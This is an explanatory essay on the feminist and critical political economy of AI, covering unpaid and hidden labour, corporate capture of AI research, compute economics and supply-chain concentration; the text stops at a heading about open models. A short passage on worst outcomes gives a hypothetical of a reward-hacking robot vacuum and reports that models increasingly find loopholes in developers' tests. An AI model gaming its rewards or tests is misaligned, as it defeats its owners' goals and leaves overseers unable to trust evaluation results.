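# Feminist and critical political economy of AI and the danger of catastrophic power concentration

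## What is the feminist and critical political economy of AI?

The feminist and critical political economy of AI is scholarship about who owns the resources AI needs, who profits from them, and whose work sustains AI. It draws on two older traditions. Critical political economy grew out of British research on the media industries in the 1970s. The form of feminist political economy most relevant here comes from the women's movement of the same decade, especially in Italy and the United States, where activists argued that housework is work and that employers benefit from it.

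### What goes into an AI model

ChatGPT and its competitors are general-purpose AI systems, meaning software that can handle many kinds of task, from writing an essay to operating a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers don't program these abilities rule by rule but show a neural network (layers of simple, interconnected processing units) a very large number of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strength of the network's connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The report, published in February 2026 and written with help from more than 100 independent experts, says developers need extensive data, specialised labour and compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Acquiring enough of these to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The most capable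 models at a given time are usually called frontier models.

AI also depends on research. Most leading models share one design, the transformer, which helps a network pick out the most relevant parts of its input. Since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from new techniques late in training and from extra compute when models are used, and less from size. Companies therefore still need data centres to answer users' questions after a model has been trained. Models also depend on the people who wrote the books and posts they learn from, and on data workers, who do the labelling, rating, writing and filtering that make them usable.

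Political economists ask who holds these ingredients and on what terms others can access them, while engineers ask how to combine them. In *The AI Matrix*, a book on AI in the world economy, Mügge, Paul and Stan ask who owns the technology, what the owners want to do with it, and who can pay for it.

### Critical political economy

In *Dismantling AI capitalism*, the communication scholar Pieter Verdegem (2022) describes critical political economy as the study of who owns and controls communication systems and how that affects society. It is called critical because its scholars start from the unequal distribution of power and want to explain and change it. They draw on Karl Marx, but not only on him.

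Verdegem applies this to AI because he regards it as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity: people use it widely, it keeps improving, and it leads to inventions in other industries. If only a few companies own such a technology, their decisions affect sectors where they have never worked. In his account of the present arrangement, which he calls "AI capitalism", companies turn social life into data that they can trade or train on, usually without meaningful consent or fair payment. They compete for the small number of experts who can build advanced models, often by buying startups; Apple bought 29 AI companies in the decade or so after 2010, and Google bought 15. They also build data centres on a scale that smaller firms and most universities cannot match, and then rent them out. His example of where this leads is OpenAI, which started as a non-profit that promised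 open research but within a few years was dominated by corporate investors, including Microsoft.

Verdegem's evidence for concentration is partly a table of stock-market values. Microsoft, for instance, went from $270 billion in April 2010 to about $1.9 trillion in April 2021. These values are weaker evidence than they look, because a share price reflects expected profit from everything a company sells, and Apple's in those years owed far more to phones than to AI. Newcomers have also emerged. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, a 2026 article in the same critical tradition, traces the valuation of Anthropic, a developer absent from Verdegem's list of giants, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to roughly $965 billion in mid-2026. Which companies dominate can evidently change fast, but Verdegem's argument depends on whether the number of dominant companies stays small.

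Verdegem's remedy is a commons, meaning shared ownership of data, compute and expertise. His account of labour is less developed. He notes the gap between star engineers with enormous salaries and the badly paid workers in AI's hidden infrastructure, but he does not discuss households or care. *Hype, Resistance, Power and Inequalities* (Xiao and Verdegem, 2025) partly addresses this omission. It warns that political economy can slide into economic reductionism, which explains everything by money and class, and proposes studying relations of power beyond class as well. Feminists made much the same complaint about Marxism half a century earlier.

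### Feminist political economy and social reproduction

Feminist political economists also count unpaid, underpaid and hidden work, much of which women do. Their central concept is social reproduction, the work of raising, feeding, teaching and caring for people, on which all paid work depends. Its best-known theorist is Silvia Federici, a writer and activist who helped start the American groups of the Wages for Housework campaign in the 1970s. In an interview with Marina Sitrin in *Social Reproduction*, Federici describes this work as having two contradictory sides, since it reproduces us both as people and as exploitable workers. A father who gets his daughter through school, for example, helps her and also supplies a worker to some future employer.

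The term "social reproduction" predates its radical use. Federici (2019), in *Social reproduction theory*, traces it to François Quesnay and other eighteenth-century French economists, who wanted to know how a society renews itself. The new claim in the 1970s was that employers profit from the unpaid work of people they never hired. Federici (1974), in *Wages against housework*, opened with the line "They say it is love. We say it is unwaged work."

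Leopoldina Fortunati, a founder of the campaign's committee in Padua, gave the idea its most systematic form in *The Arcana of Reproduction* (1981). *Silvia Federici on The Arcana of Reproduction* (Federici, 2025), a foreword to that book, explains that employers buy labour power, a person's capacity to work. That capacity runs down every day, so somebody has to restore it by cooking, cleaning and comforting, and over a lifetime replace it by raising children. The wage goes to one person, typically the husband in the families Fortunati had in mind, but it also keeps a second person at work who never appears on the payroll, so the employer gets "two workers for the price of one". Because housework looks like a personal favour between people who love each other, hardly anyone notices that the employer benefits from it. Fortunati's single-earner couple is now dated, though someone still has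 to do the work. Since 1981, women in Europe and the United States have taken paid jobs, immigrant women have taken over much of the domestic work, and companies have come to sell a good part of it.

Marxists disagree about whether housework creates value in Marx's sense. Those who deny it argue that value arises when workers make things for sale, and a mother who cooks dinner sells nothing. Federici answers that producing the workers who create value must itself create value, and that women who concede the point weaken their position in bargaining with employers and the state. The claim's usefulness in bargaining doesn't make it true. The dispute matters little for AI, though, because a laboratory needs engineers whom other people fed, taught and nursed, whether or not that work creates value in Marx's sense.

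The University of Washington's *The Gendered Geographies of AI Labor* (2026), for example, begins with the "Silicon Valley wife", the subject of a stock joke about yoga and stock options. She arranges the child care, meals, school places, visa paperwork and moves between cities, which lets her husband present his long day at the laboratory as pure technical intensity. The essay also discusses women engineers, who often end up with the documentation, mentoring and conflict resolution that hold a team together, and "clickworkers", who label images and rank a chatbot's answers for small payments at the far end of an outsourcing chain. It does not measure how much of the household work falls to women, so it illustrates the concept more than it proves anything.

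The essay does cite numbers on the related subject of office jobs that AI is changing. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, estimated that 36% of female workers and 25% of male workers are in occupations where OpenAI's GPT-4 model could cut the time tasks take by at least half. The essay points out that saving time on tasks is not the same as losing a job.

Some writers stretch the concept further. Hoang Minh (2026), in *From Machinery to Social Reproduction*, argues that companies now capture care, conversation and affection as data, and profit from them without recognising them as labour. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares every internet user, of whatever gender, to a housewife doing essential and mostly unpaid work. The comparison fits in that companies gain from activity that people don't regard as work. But somebody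 who stops posting photographs loses little, whereas a parent isn't free to stop feeding a child, and exploitation in Fortunati's sense depends on that lack of freedom.

### Data feminism

Most people meet feminist criticism of AI through bias, such as face-recognition software that fails on Black women's faces. *Thinking beyond Bias* (Mohla, Bagh and Guha, 2024) argues that this focus is too narrow, and that anyone studying AI and gendered labour has to look at the political economy in which companies develop AI. *Data Feminism* (D'Ignazio and Klein, 2020) turned a similar view into seven principles for people who work with data, and *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) adapts them to AI. Both start from intersectional feminism, which Black feminists in the United States did much to develop and which treats gender, race and class as connected sources of advantage and disadvantage.

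| Principle | What it means for AI, with Klein and D’Ignazio's examples |
|---|---|
| Examine power | Ask who gains from a system and who loses. Landlords can buy software that scores tenants from eviction and arrest records; tenants have nothing similar for checking on landlords. |
| Challenge power | Act on the answer. An Indigenous-led group in New Zealand is training a speech-to-text system to help revive the Māori language. |
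| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | Question fixed categories, such as software that claims to detect a person's gender, and the rankings that come with them. |
| Elevate emotion and embodiment | Treat lived experience as knowledge. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini used her own face to expose the errors of face recognition. |
| Embrace pluralism | Involve the people concerned before building anything. Activists who document killings of women wanted help finding news reports and turned down full automation. |
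| Consider context | Record where data came from and under what conditions people produced it. |
| Make labor visible | Recognise and value everyone whose work goes into a system, including annotators and content moderators. |

Klein and D’Ignazio also float two further principles, on environmental damage and on consent.

"Make labor visible" is the most relevant principle here because it connects data feminism to Federici and Fortunati. Klein and D'Ignazio observe that the data industry ranks credentialed data scientists at the top and annotators at the bottom, along lines of gender, race and colonial history. But visibility is a modest demand compared with the Wages for Housework campaign's demand for money, because a company can thank its annotators by name without paying them more or giving them any say.

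### What the two lines of work share, and where they part

The best-known work on corporate power over AI does not always call itself feminist. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, wrote an influential essay on research capture, meaning industry's influence over what researchers study. The institute's *Artificial Power* takes up her point and argues, in terms close to Verdegem's, that building ever larger models takes enormous resources, which AI companies "own and control". Klein and D'Ignazio also draw on the idea of research capture. They admit that their 2020 book only touched on corporate influence, and say the near-total capture of AI research since then has convinced them that economic power must be central to any examination of power.

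On both accounts, the people who control the resources largely determine what AI is for. Verdegem and AI Now start with companies and their assets, while Federici starts with housework. The difference matters in practice, because taking every large data centre into public ownership would answer much of Verdegem's complaint but would not by itself raise an annotator's pay or relieve anyone of housework. Federici cites the precedent of Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser, whose government made social reproduction a public concern and invested in it, yet never paid the women who did the work. The feminist approach has the opposite weakness, since studying only households would reveal very little about who controls the supply of chips.

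### Two questions about the worst outcomes

Unequal power is common, but it usually leaves voters, courts or competitors some means of pushing back. Catastrophic power concentration is a situation in which a few people make the most important decisions and nobody else can check or remove them. Verdegem describes something close to this when he warns that a handful of companies alone may have the economic power to make political decisions about AI. But the measures he discusses, such as antitrust law and public ownership, require a state that can still impose its will on those companies. It is unclear whether his analysis applies if no state can.

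It is also unclear whether the analysis covers AI systems that act against everyone's wishes, including their owners'. A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each gram of dirt it collects might learn to empty its bin onto the carpet and collect the same dirt again.

Political economists usually worry about whose goals an AI system serves, rather than whether it does what its owner wants. *The political economy of AI*, a book chapter on regulation, starts from the premise that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective. Because people have different objectives, the system produces winners and losers, so the chapter proposes democratic control of algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. But a system that fails to do what its owner wants would fail a democratic owner just as surely as a corporate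 one. Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) classed "alignment" among the hypothetical future harms that people in positions of power stress while others document the damage AI does now. But by February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it had become more common for models to find loopholes in the tests that developers set them.

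## How do companies shape what AI researchers study?

The idea that industry has captured AI research owes most to Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now and former head of Google's Open Research Group. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that the celebrated advances of the 2010s came mainly from data and compute held by a few technology companies, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012, fits her description. Its designers used graphics chips to train a long-established kind of network on more than a million labelled photographs.

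Universities depend on the companies for the resources they need to study such systems. This dependence affects which questions researchers ask, because a project can't start unless someone supplies the data and compute. It affects careers and makes dissent risky, since the firms a scholar might criticise are also possible funders and employers. Companies are therefore well placed to shape, in Whittaker's words, "what we do—and do not—know about AI", while policymakers and the public lose knowledge they need.

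Whittaker probably underrates the role of new ideas in AI progress. The transformer was a real scientific advance, but it came from researchers at Google. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* uses it to show that basic and applied research overlap in AI, so universities can't expect to keep the basic research while companies turn it into products. Giving ideas more credit than Whittaker does therefore makes universities' dependence on companies look worse.

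### How far does the Cold War comparison hold?

Whittaker compares today's companies with the American military, which she says shaped what academics produced during the Cold War and punished those who dissented. Informed Comment (2024), a politics blog, quotes the historian Stuart Leslie as saying that the Department of Defense became "the biggest patron of American science" in the decade after the Second World War. The comparison is a good one because a patron can shape research without falsifying anything. If it funds some subjects and not others, after a generation the favoured subjects have the professors, the laboratories and the students.

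But the Pentagon influenced research through grants, and companies pay for only a small part of academic AI research. Their influence comes from owning the equipment, and often the systems being studied. A physicist with a Navy grant rarely needed the Navy's permission to study an atom, whereas a researcher who wants to know how OpenAI trained ChatGPT can only ask OpenAI. There are also several competing companies, so a scientist who falls out with Google can apply to Anthropic. On the other hand, Congress could question the Pentagon's research budget, but no elected body decides what a company's laboratory studies.

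The Cold War offers a mildly encouraging precedent for remedies. As civilian bodies such as the National Institutes of Health grew, the Pentagon's share of federal research spending fell, although it still spent billions and its funding is now rising again.

### Five channels of influence

Companies recruited 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020, according to a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, as summarised by Brookings. Their hiring of AI professors from American computer science departments had also grown eightfold since 2006. Companies' hiring of new PhDs has since levelled off. In the United States and Canada, companies hired 280 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number who went to universities rose from 79 to 145, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report*, a yearly statistical survey. Companies still hired 63%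 of the 2024 graduates.

**Joint posts.** Members of OpenAI's "Economists in Residence" programme join its team part-time and lead their own work. One of them, Annie Liang, is also an associate professor at Northwestern University. Someone in this position can study data that no outsider sees, but also has a reason not to quarrel with the company.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. Companies funded under 1% of papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of papers and public and non-profit bodies funded 51%; the rest named no funder. These figures are minimums, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and the count excludes gifts in kind, such as free computing time.

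**Compute.** Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies' image-recognition models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than those from universities. Canada's national computing platform for academics could meet only about a fifth of the demand for graphics processors. Ahmed and Wahed called this trend the "de-democratisation" of AI in 2020, and Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues warned in 2024 that the compute divide threatened both academic contributions and independent scrutiny. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) draws on both studies and adds that cloud companies' free credits may steer universities towards topics that suit their platforms. This is plausible, but Marciniak doesn't measure it.

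AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the people who are prominent there help decide what counts as good work. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) recorded each author's employer for 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. At least one author worked for a company in 28% of the papers, and in more than a third of those from 2024. The share was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, and 18% at workshops. Only about a tenth of the papers with company authors came from companies alone, so most were collaborations with academics. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue that companies have captured even FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and that it neglects the people whom algorithms harm most.

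### How large is industry's share?

The answer depends heavily on what one counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supplies most of the recent numbers.

| Measure | Industry's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 87 of 95 | Stanford HAI |
| New AI PhDs in the US and Canada, 2024 | 63% | Stanford HAI |
| Language-processing papers with a company author, 2024 | More than a third | Bosten and Kleinberg |
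| AI publications worldwide, 2024 | 11.5% | Stanford HAI |
| Papers at ten top conferences with company funding, 2022 | 9% | Gnewuch and Ruas |
| 100 most-cited AI publications, 2024 | 6 | Stanford HAI |

Universities produced only one of the notable models on their own but 68% of the publications. Part of the gap comes from how each is counted. The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, partly for being state of the art, which is very expensive to achieve, whereas the publication count includes every minor paper. The figure of six highly cited publications, down from 19 in 2022, excludes work that companies wrote jointly with universities, and it may change as citations accumulate.

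Still, the numbers fit a narrower version of Whittaker's thesis, in which companies dominate the building of leading models but not AI research as a whole. Mathematicians can prove theorems about learning with little help from Google, but researchers who study frontier models depend heavily on the companies that build them, and those companies are disclosing less. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims. The fall in industry's share of papers may even be a bad sign, since Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies are bypassing conferences and publishing through their own channels.

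Researchers can partly escape company influence. Olmo 3.1 Think, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because the institute carefully selected its training data. This is good evidence that researchers can achieve a lot with less money, although the institute's founder, Paul Allen, made his fortune at Microsoft.

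### Do companies set the agenda?

People who talk about corporate capture often conflate the claims that companies set the research agenda, suppress findings and bias results. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The most careful study of corporate agenda-setting is about social media research, which involves some of the same companies. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of the articles, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but a reader could have discovered a tie from the article itself in only 20%. When the researchers grouped the articles into five topics by shared references, they found that ties were unusually common in work on why people share false news and unusually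 rare in work on how platforms themselves operate.

One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blames users over research that blames products, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't show that company money caused it. Meta might fund people who already study false headlines, or researchers without company ties might find platform design more interesting. Even then, the money would matter because it determines whose work grows. The top 10% of authors received 79% of the company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration, and articles with company ties attracted about twice as much attention as the others.

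The direct evidence on AI is thinner. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, against 75% for papers with other funders and 72% for papers with none. The four main fields were the same for all the groups. These small differences are weak evidence that companies have captured the research agenda. They also found that industry-funded papers tend to cite one another, but this doesn't show much either, since publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each do so even more strongly.

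Industry-funded papers are cited more, with a median of 86 citations against 44 for papers with other funders and 10 for papers with none. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups, but this comparison is unsound. They appear to have divided each group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) by its number of papers. An h-index grows much more slowly than the number of papers, so this method inflates the figure for the smallest group, here the industry-funded papers.

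These studies can't measure research that nobody attempted. If a university never plans a study because it can't get access to a frontier model, there is no paper to count. This is the strongest argument that companies set the research agenda, and also the hardest to test.

### Do companies suppress findings?

The best-known documented case of this is that of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the risks of ever larger language models, including bias and environmental costs. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. The company said the paper overlooked relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. She says the company fired her. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, appeared the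 next year at FAccT, the conference that Young and colleagues consider captured.

Google failed to suppress the paper, but Gebru lost her job over the dispute, and other employees will have noticed. The same month, Reuters reported on documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. In a comment that the AI Now Institute republished, Whittaker predicted a clearer split between research at companies and research at institutes like hers. Co-authorship in natural language processing shows no such split, though one may have occurred among critics.

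More recently, Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, as the *Financial Times* first reported in April 2025 and Fortune (2026) recounts. Drawing on the same reporting, Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the laboratory had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's own models and work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Fear of competition or of a public quarrel might explain why it held back both, though embarrassment alone would not. Whatever the motive, outsiders learn less about both companies' models.

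OpenAI has faced a similar accusation about its economic research. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a *WIRED* report in which four anonymous sources said that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, moved to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

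All these cases involve companies' own employees, over whom an employer has obvious power, so they provide little evidence about professors with company grants. We also can't use them to estimate how common suppression is, because successful suppression leaves no public record.

### Do companies bias results?

Most of the evidence here comes from other fields. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of medical research, which found that studies sponsored by drug companies tended to favour the sponsors. They also cite an analysis of nutrition research, which found that studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry funding. As in AI, research in both fields is expensive and the results are worth money to companies.

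Nobody seems to have compared the conclusions of AI papers with and without company ties. Gnewuch and Ruas counted funding, and Bosten and Kleinberg counted affiliations. Bosten and Kleinberg note that a conflict of interest doesn't mean a researcher has acted on it. They propose that authors declare such conflicts when they submit a paper, which the main association for language-processing research doesn't require at its conferences.

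*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had company ties that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. Readers deserved to know about these ties because new rules could affect those companies, but the ties don't refute the article's argument.

### Companies also pay for criticism and open research

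Companies' defenders can point to much research that doesn't look captured by industry. Meta created PyTorch, a free software library that many academics use. Gebru worked for Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published their 2018 study of racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition, which tested Microsoft's product among others. Brookings credits FutureTech, an MIT project whose funders include Microsoft and IBM, with supporting its analysis of industry's influence on AI research.

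Whittaker replies that companies co-opt criticism by funding and promoting their weakest critics. The Brookings proposals partly fit this description, since they include public computing for universities, better academic salaries and access for auditors, but no limits on what companies may own. Yet they could simply reflect what Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson believe. The theory would become unfalsifiable if critics with company money counted as co-opted and critics without it counted as marginalised. A fair test would compare the two groups' recommendations, ideally before and after the first group received the money.

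The more basic objection is that dependence doesn't show bias. Astronomers depend on whoever runs the telescope, and people don't doubt their findings for that reason. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a paper because of its funding, but it works less well against Whittaker, whose main concern is what goes unstudied. AI companies also have a stake in the results that telescope owners don't, since they stand to lose money if researchers find that their models are unsafe.

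### Safety research depends on companies too

Researchers who study whether AI models are dangerous need access to the most capable ones, and often need the companies' money as well, so Whittaker's argument applies to them too. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. The worry may be sincere, since a thorough evaluation can reveal how a model works, but a company that can edit or delay a report to protect its secrets could also use that power to hide a dangerous result.

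The evidence on how much companies control their own researchers is mixed. In October 2026, three former safety researchers accused OpenAI of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI, which the company denied, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). A week earlier, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies. Such researchers are scarce and rivals would hire them, so they have bargaining power that few university researchers share. Outside evaluators who protest too loudly can lose access to the next model.

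## Why do computing power and data gather in a few companies?

Outside researchers depend on AI companies largely because so few organisations can afford to build a frontier model. Much of the explanation lies in the way costs behave. Building a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Let *F* be that fixed cost, *n* the number of users and *c* the cost of serving each one. The company's total cost is *F* + *cn*, and dividing by *n* gives the cost per user:

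average cost = *F*/*n* + *c*

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build and $2 a year to serve to each user. A company with 100 million users spends $12 per user, $10 on building and $2 on serving. A rival with an identical model and 10 million users spends $102 per user, $100 on building and $2 on serving. If both charge $15, the larger company makes $300 million and the smaller one loses $87 on every user. Economists call this fall in cost per user an economy of scale. When it is so strong that one company can supply everybody more cheaply than two could, they call the market a natural monopoly, and the usual example is a town's water pipes.

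The advantage shrinks when serving costs are high. If *c* were $200, the two companies would pay $210 and $300, so the smaller company's cost would be 43% higher instead of more than eight times as high. Serving costs are substantial for the newest models. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. More users would have lowered Moonshot's average cost, but it didn't have the machines to serve them.

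We can also use the formula to work out how many companies a market can support. At a price *p*, a company breaks even with *F*/(*p* − *c*) users. At a price of $20 in the example, that is about 56 million users, so a market of 300 million can support five companies. If the cost of building a model rises to $5 billion and nothing else changes, each company needs about 278 million users, and the market can support only one.

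This is the central worry of the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and they infer that the number of companies a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast. But the market is growing too. In the example, five times as many users would make room for five companies again, and they say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

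One model can also do many jobs, such as correcting prose, planning holidays and checking code. Adapting it to a particular job, called fine-tuning, costs much less than building it. If each adaptation cost $20 million, one company could build a $1 billion model and adapt it to ten uses for $1.2 billion, while ten specialists who each built and adapted their own model would spend $10.2 billion. Economists call this saving an economy of scope. It therefore makes sense for specialists to rent or download somebody else's model and stay in business as customers.

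### Data and feedback

Data can give a large company a further advantage, because it can train on its many users' questions and corrections, and the improved model may attract more users. Korinek and Vipra think this loop is real but not the main source of better models. The ten-millionth request for a banana bread recipe, for example, probably improves a model very little. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a company that is behind can even benefit if extra data loses its value quickly enough.

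But the loop may be getting stronger. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models, which users can reach only through the company's own service, may pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback. A developer who gives a model away doesn't automatically see what people do with it on their own computers.

Some companies also own platforms that supply training data. Google can train on YouTube videos, Meta on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Elon Musk's xAI on posts from X. Newcomers have to find text elsewhere, and by 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software. Privacy rules against passing personal data between companies protect users but can also favour the companies that already have the most. Developers increasingly make up for the shortage by generating training data with models,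 which takes more compute.

Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that search engines and social networks did not have. AI models now help write the software for their successors, so the company with the best model may improve fastest. Whether its lead keeps growing depends on how quickly progress gets harder. But AI lacks much of the network effect that made social media so concentrated, because a ChatGPT user gains little when a friend joins.

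### Chip makers, cloud companies and model makers

A new AI company needs enormous computing power long before its revenue can pay for it. Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, have that computing power and want customers, so they invest. By late 2024, Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider. Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, invested in OpenAI, the French company Mistral and others that need its chips. These investors can get part of their money back when the AI companies pay them for chips or cloud services.

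These deals give the investor leverage. Korinek and Vipra point out that Microsoft was developing its own models and could have used OpenAI's dependence on its computers to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI had some bargaining power too. In its October 2024 funding round, it insisted that investors, including Nvidia, not fund its rivals.

Large companies can also take over a rival without formally buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Inflection still existed, but without most of the people who had made it a competitor. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI.

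Common ownership along a supply chain can lower prices for customers, because a company that makes its own chips doesn't pay another company's profit margin on them. Google's in-house chips also reduce its dependence on Nvidia. Common ownership does harm when the owner denies its rivals something they can't get elsewhere. Marciniak adds that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier, so a wide choice of chatbots is poor evidence of competition.

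### Did the market become a monopoly?

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly and competition among weaker models to be intense.

When Korinek and Vipra wrote their first version, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Their 2024 revision, fourteen months later, described "fierce competition". By then, sixteen laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. In a popular ranking where users compare two models' answers, the top model was expected to beat the runner-up only 55% of the time. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

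According to many observers, prices had fallen until they barely covered the cost of serving users. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more customer. In the formula, the price is then *c*, and no seller earns back *F*.

Companies can't keep losing money forever, so the price war doesn't refute the original argument. Many digital platforms of the early 2000s also competed at a loss in crowded markets for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Investors accept the losses because they hope to own a survivor. But the theory is hard to disprove if its supporters can always say that the shake-out hasn't come yet. A better test is whether companies abandon the frontier as it gets more expensive. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI apparently left partly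 because of the expense, but other companies replaced them.

### Where is the supply chain narrowest?

Most debate about monopoly in AI concerns the companies that make models. Akimitsu (2026) measures concentration from mining to chatbots in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of supply-chain chokepoints. The study uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard tool of competition authorities. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. Four companies with 25% each score 4 × 625 = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

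| Layer | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Top company, 19% | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Top three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| AI chips | One company, 86% | Not calculated |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | Top company, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC of Taiwan, 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | ASML of the Netherlands, 100% | About 10,000 |
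| Cobalt refining | China, 79% | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |

Concentration is greatest in lithography and gallium, a metal used in chips. Akimitsu didn't calculate a concentration index for AI chips, but one company's 86% share alone would make it at least 7,396. Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises from the models towards the raw materials. This is roughly true, but copper mining's index is only 1,206, about the same as the models'.

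The figures for minerals are shares by country, and those for chips are shares by company. A country with 99% of the world's gallium may contain several competing producers, so it is a monopoly only if its government acts as a monopolist. China's government did so when it began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu's concentration index for models, based on the number released, is near 500 by developer but above 5,000 by country. Of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 sample, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68.

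The low score for the use of models may understate concentration. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. People who choose such a service are the most likely to shop around, and Chinese open-weight models had about two-thirds of its traffic in July 2026. Akimitsu acknowledges that OpenRouter is only one platform. By contrast, Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI's products and the Microsoft products built on its models took 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. That share alone would give an index of 4,761. The market has changed a lot since then, but the two measures also differ because they count different customers' choices. An index calculated from market shares also ignores investments between companies, so it would count Microsoft and OpenAI as unrelated.

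A price rise can usually hurt AI companies only if the input is expensive. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely matter, but a chip maker that can't get any may have to stop production. Akimitsu therefore treats the upstream monopolies mainly as a danger to supply.

The monopolies in minerals mostly result from investment rather than geology. China has about 1% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of its cobalt. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium dissolved in it. They could recover it without opening a new mine. New refineries take years to build, and an established producer can cut its prices until the newcomer fails.

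Electricity has no dominant supplier, but it is scarce in practice. A new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. A company that has already secured power for its data centres has an advantage that a rival can't quickly buy.

Although American courts could break up a cloud company, no court can create a competitor to ASML. Governments can influence these upstream layers through export controls and subsidies, which Akimitsu thinks matter more there than competition law. This complicates the political economy of Verdegem and AI Now, who concentrate on corporations, because the most powerful owner or gatekeeper at the mining end of the supply chain is often a state.

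### Can open models keep the market competitive?

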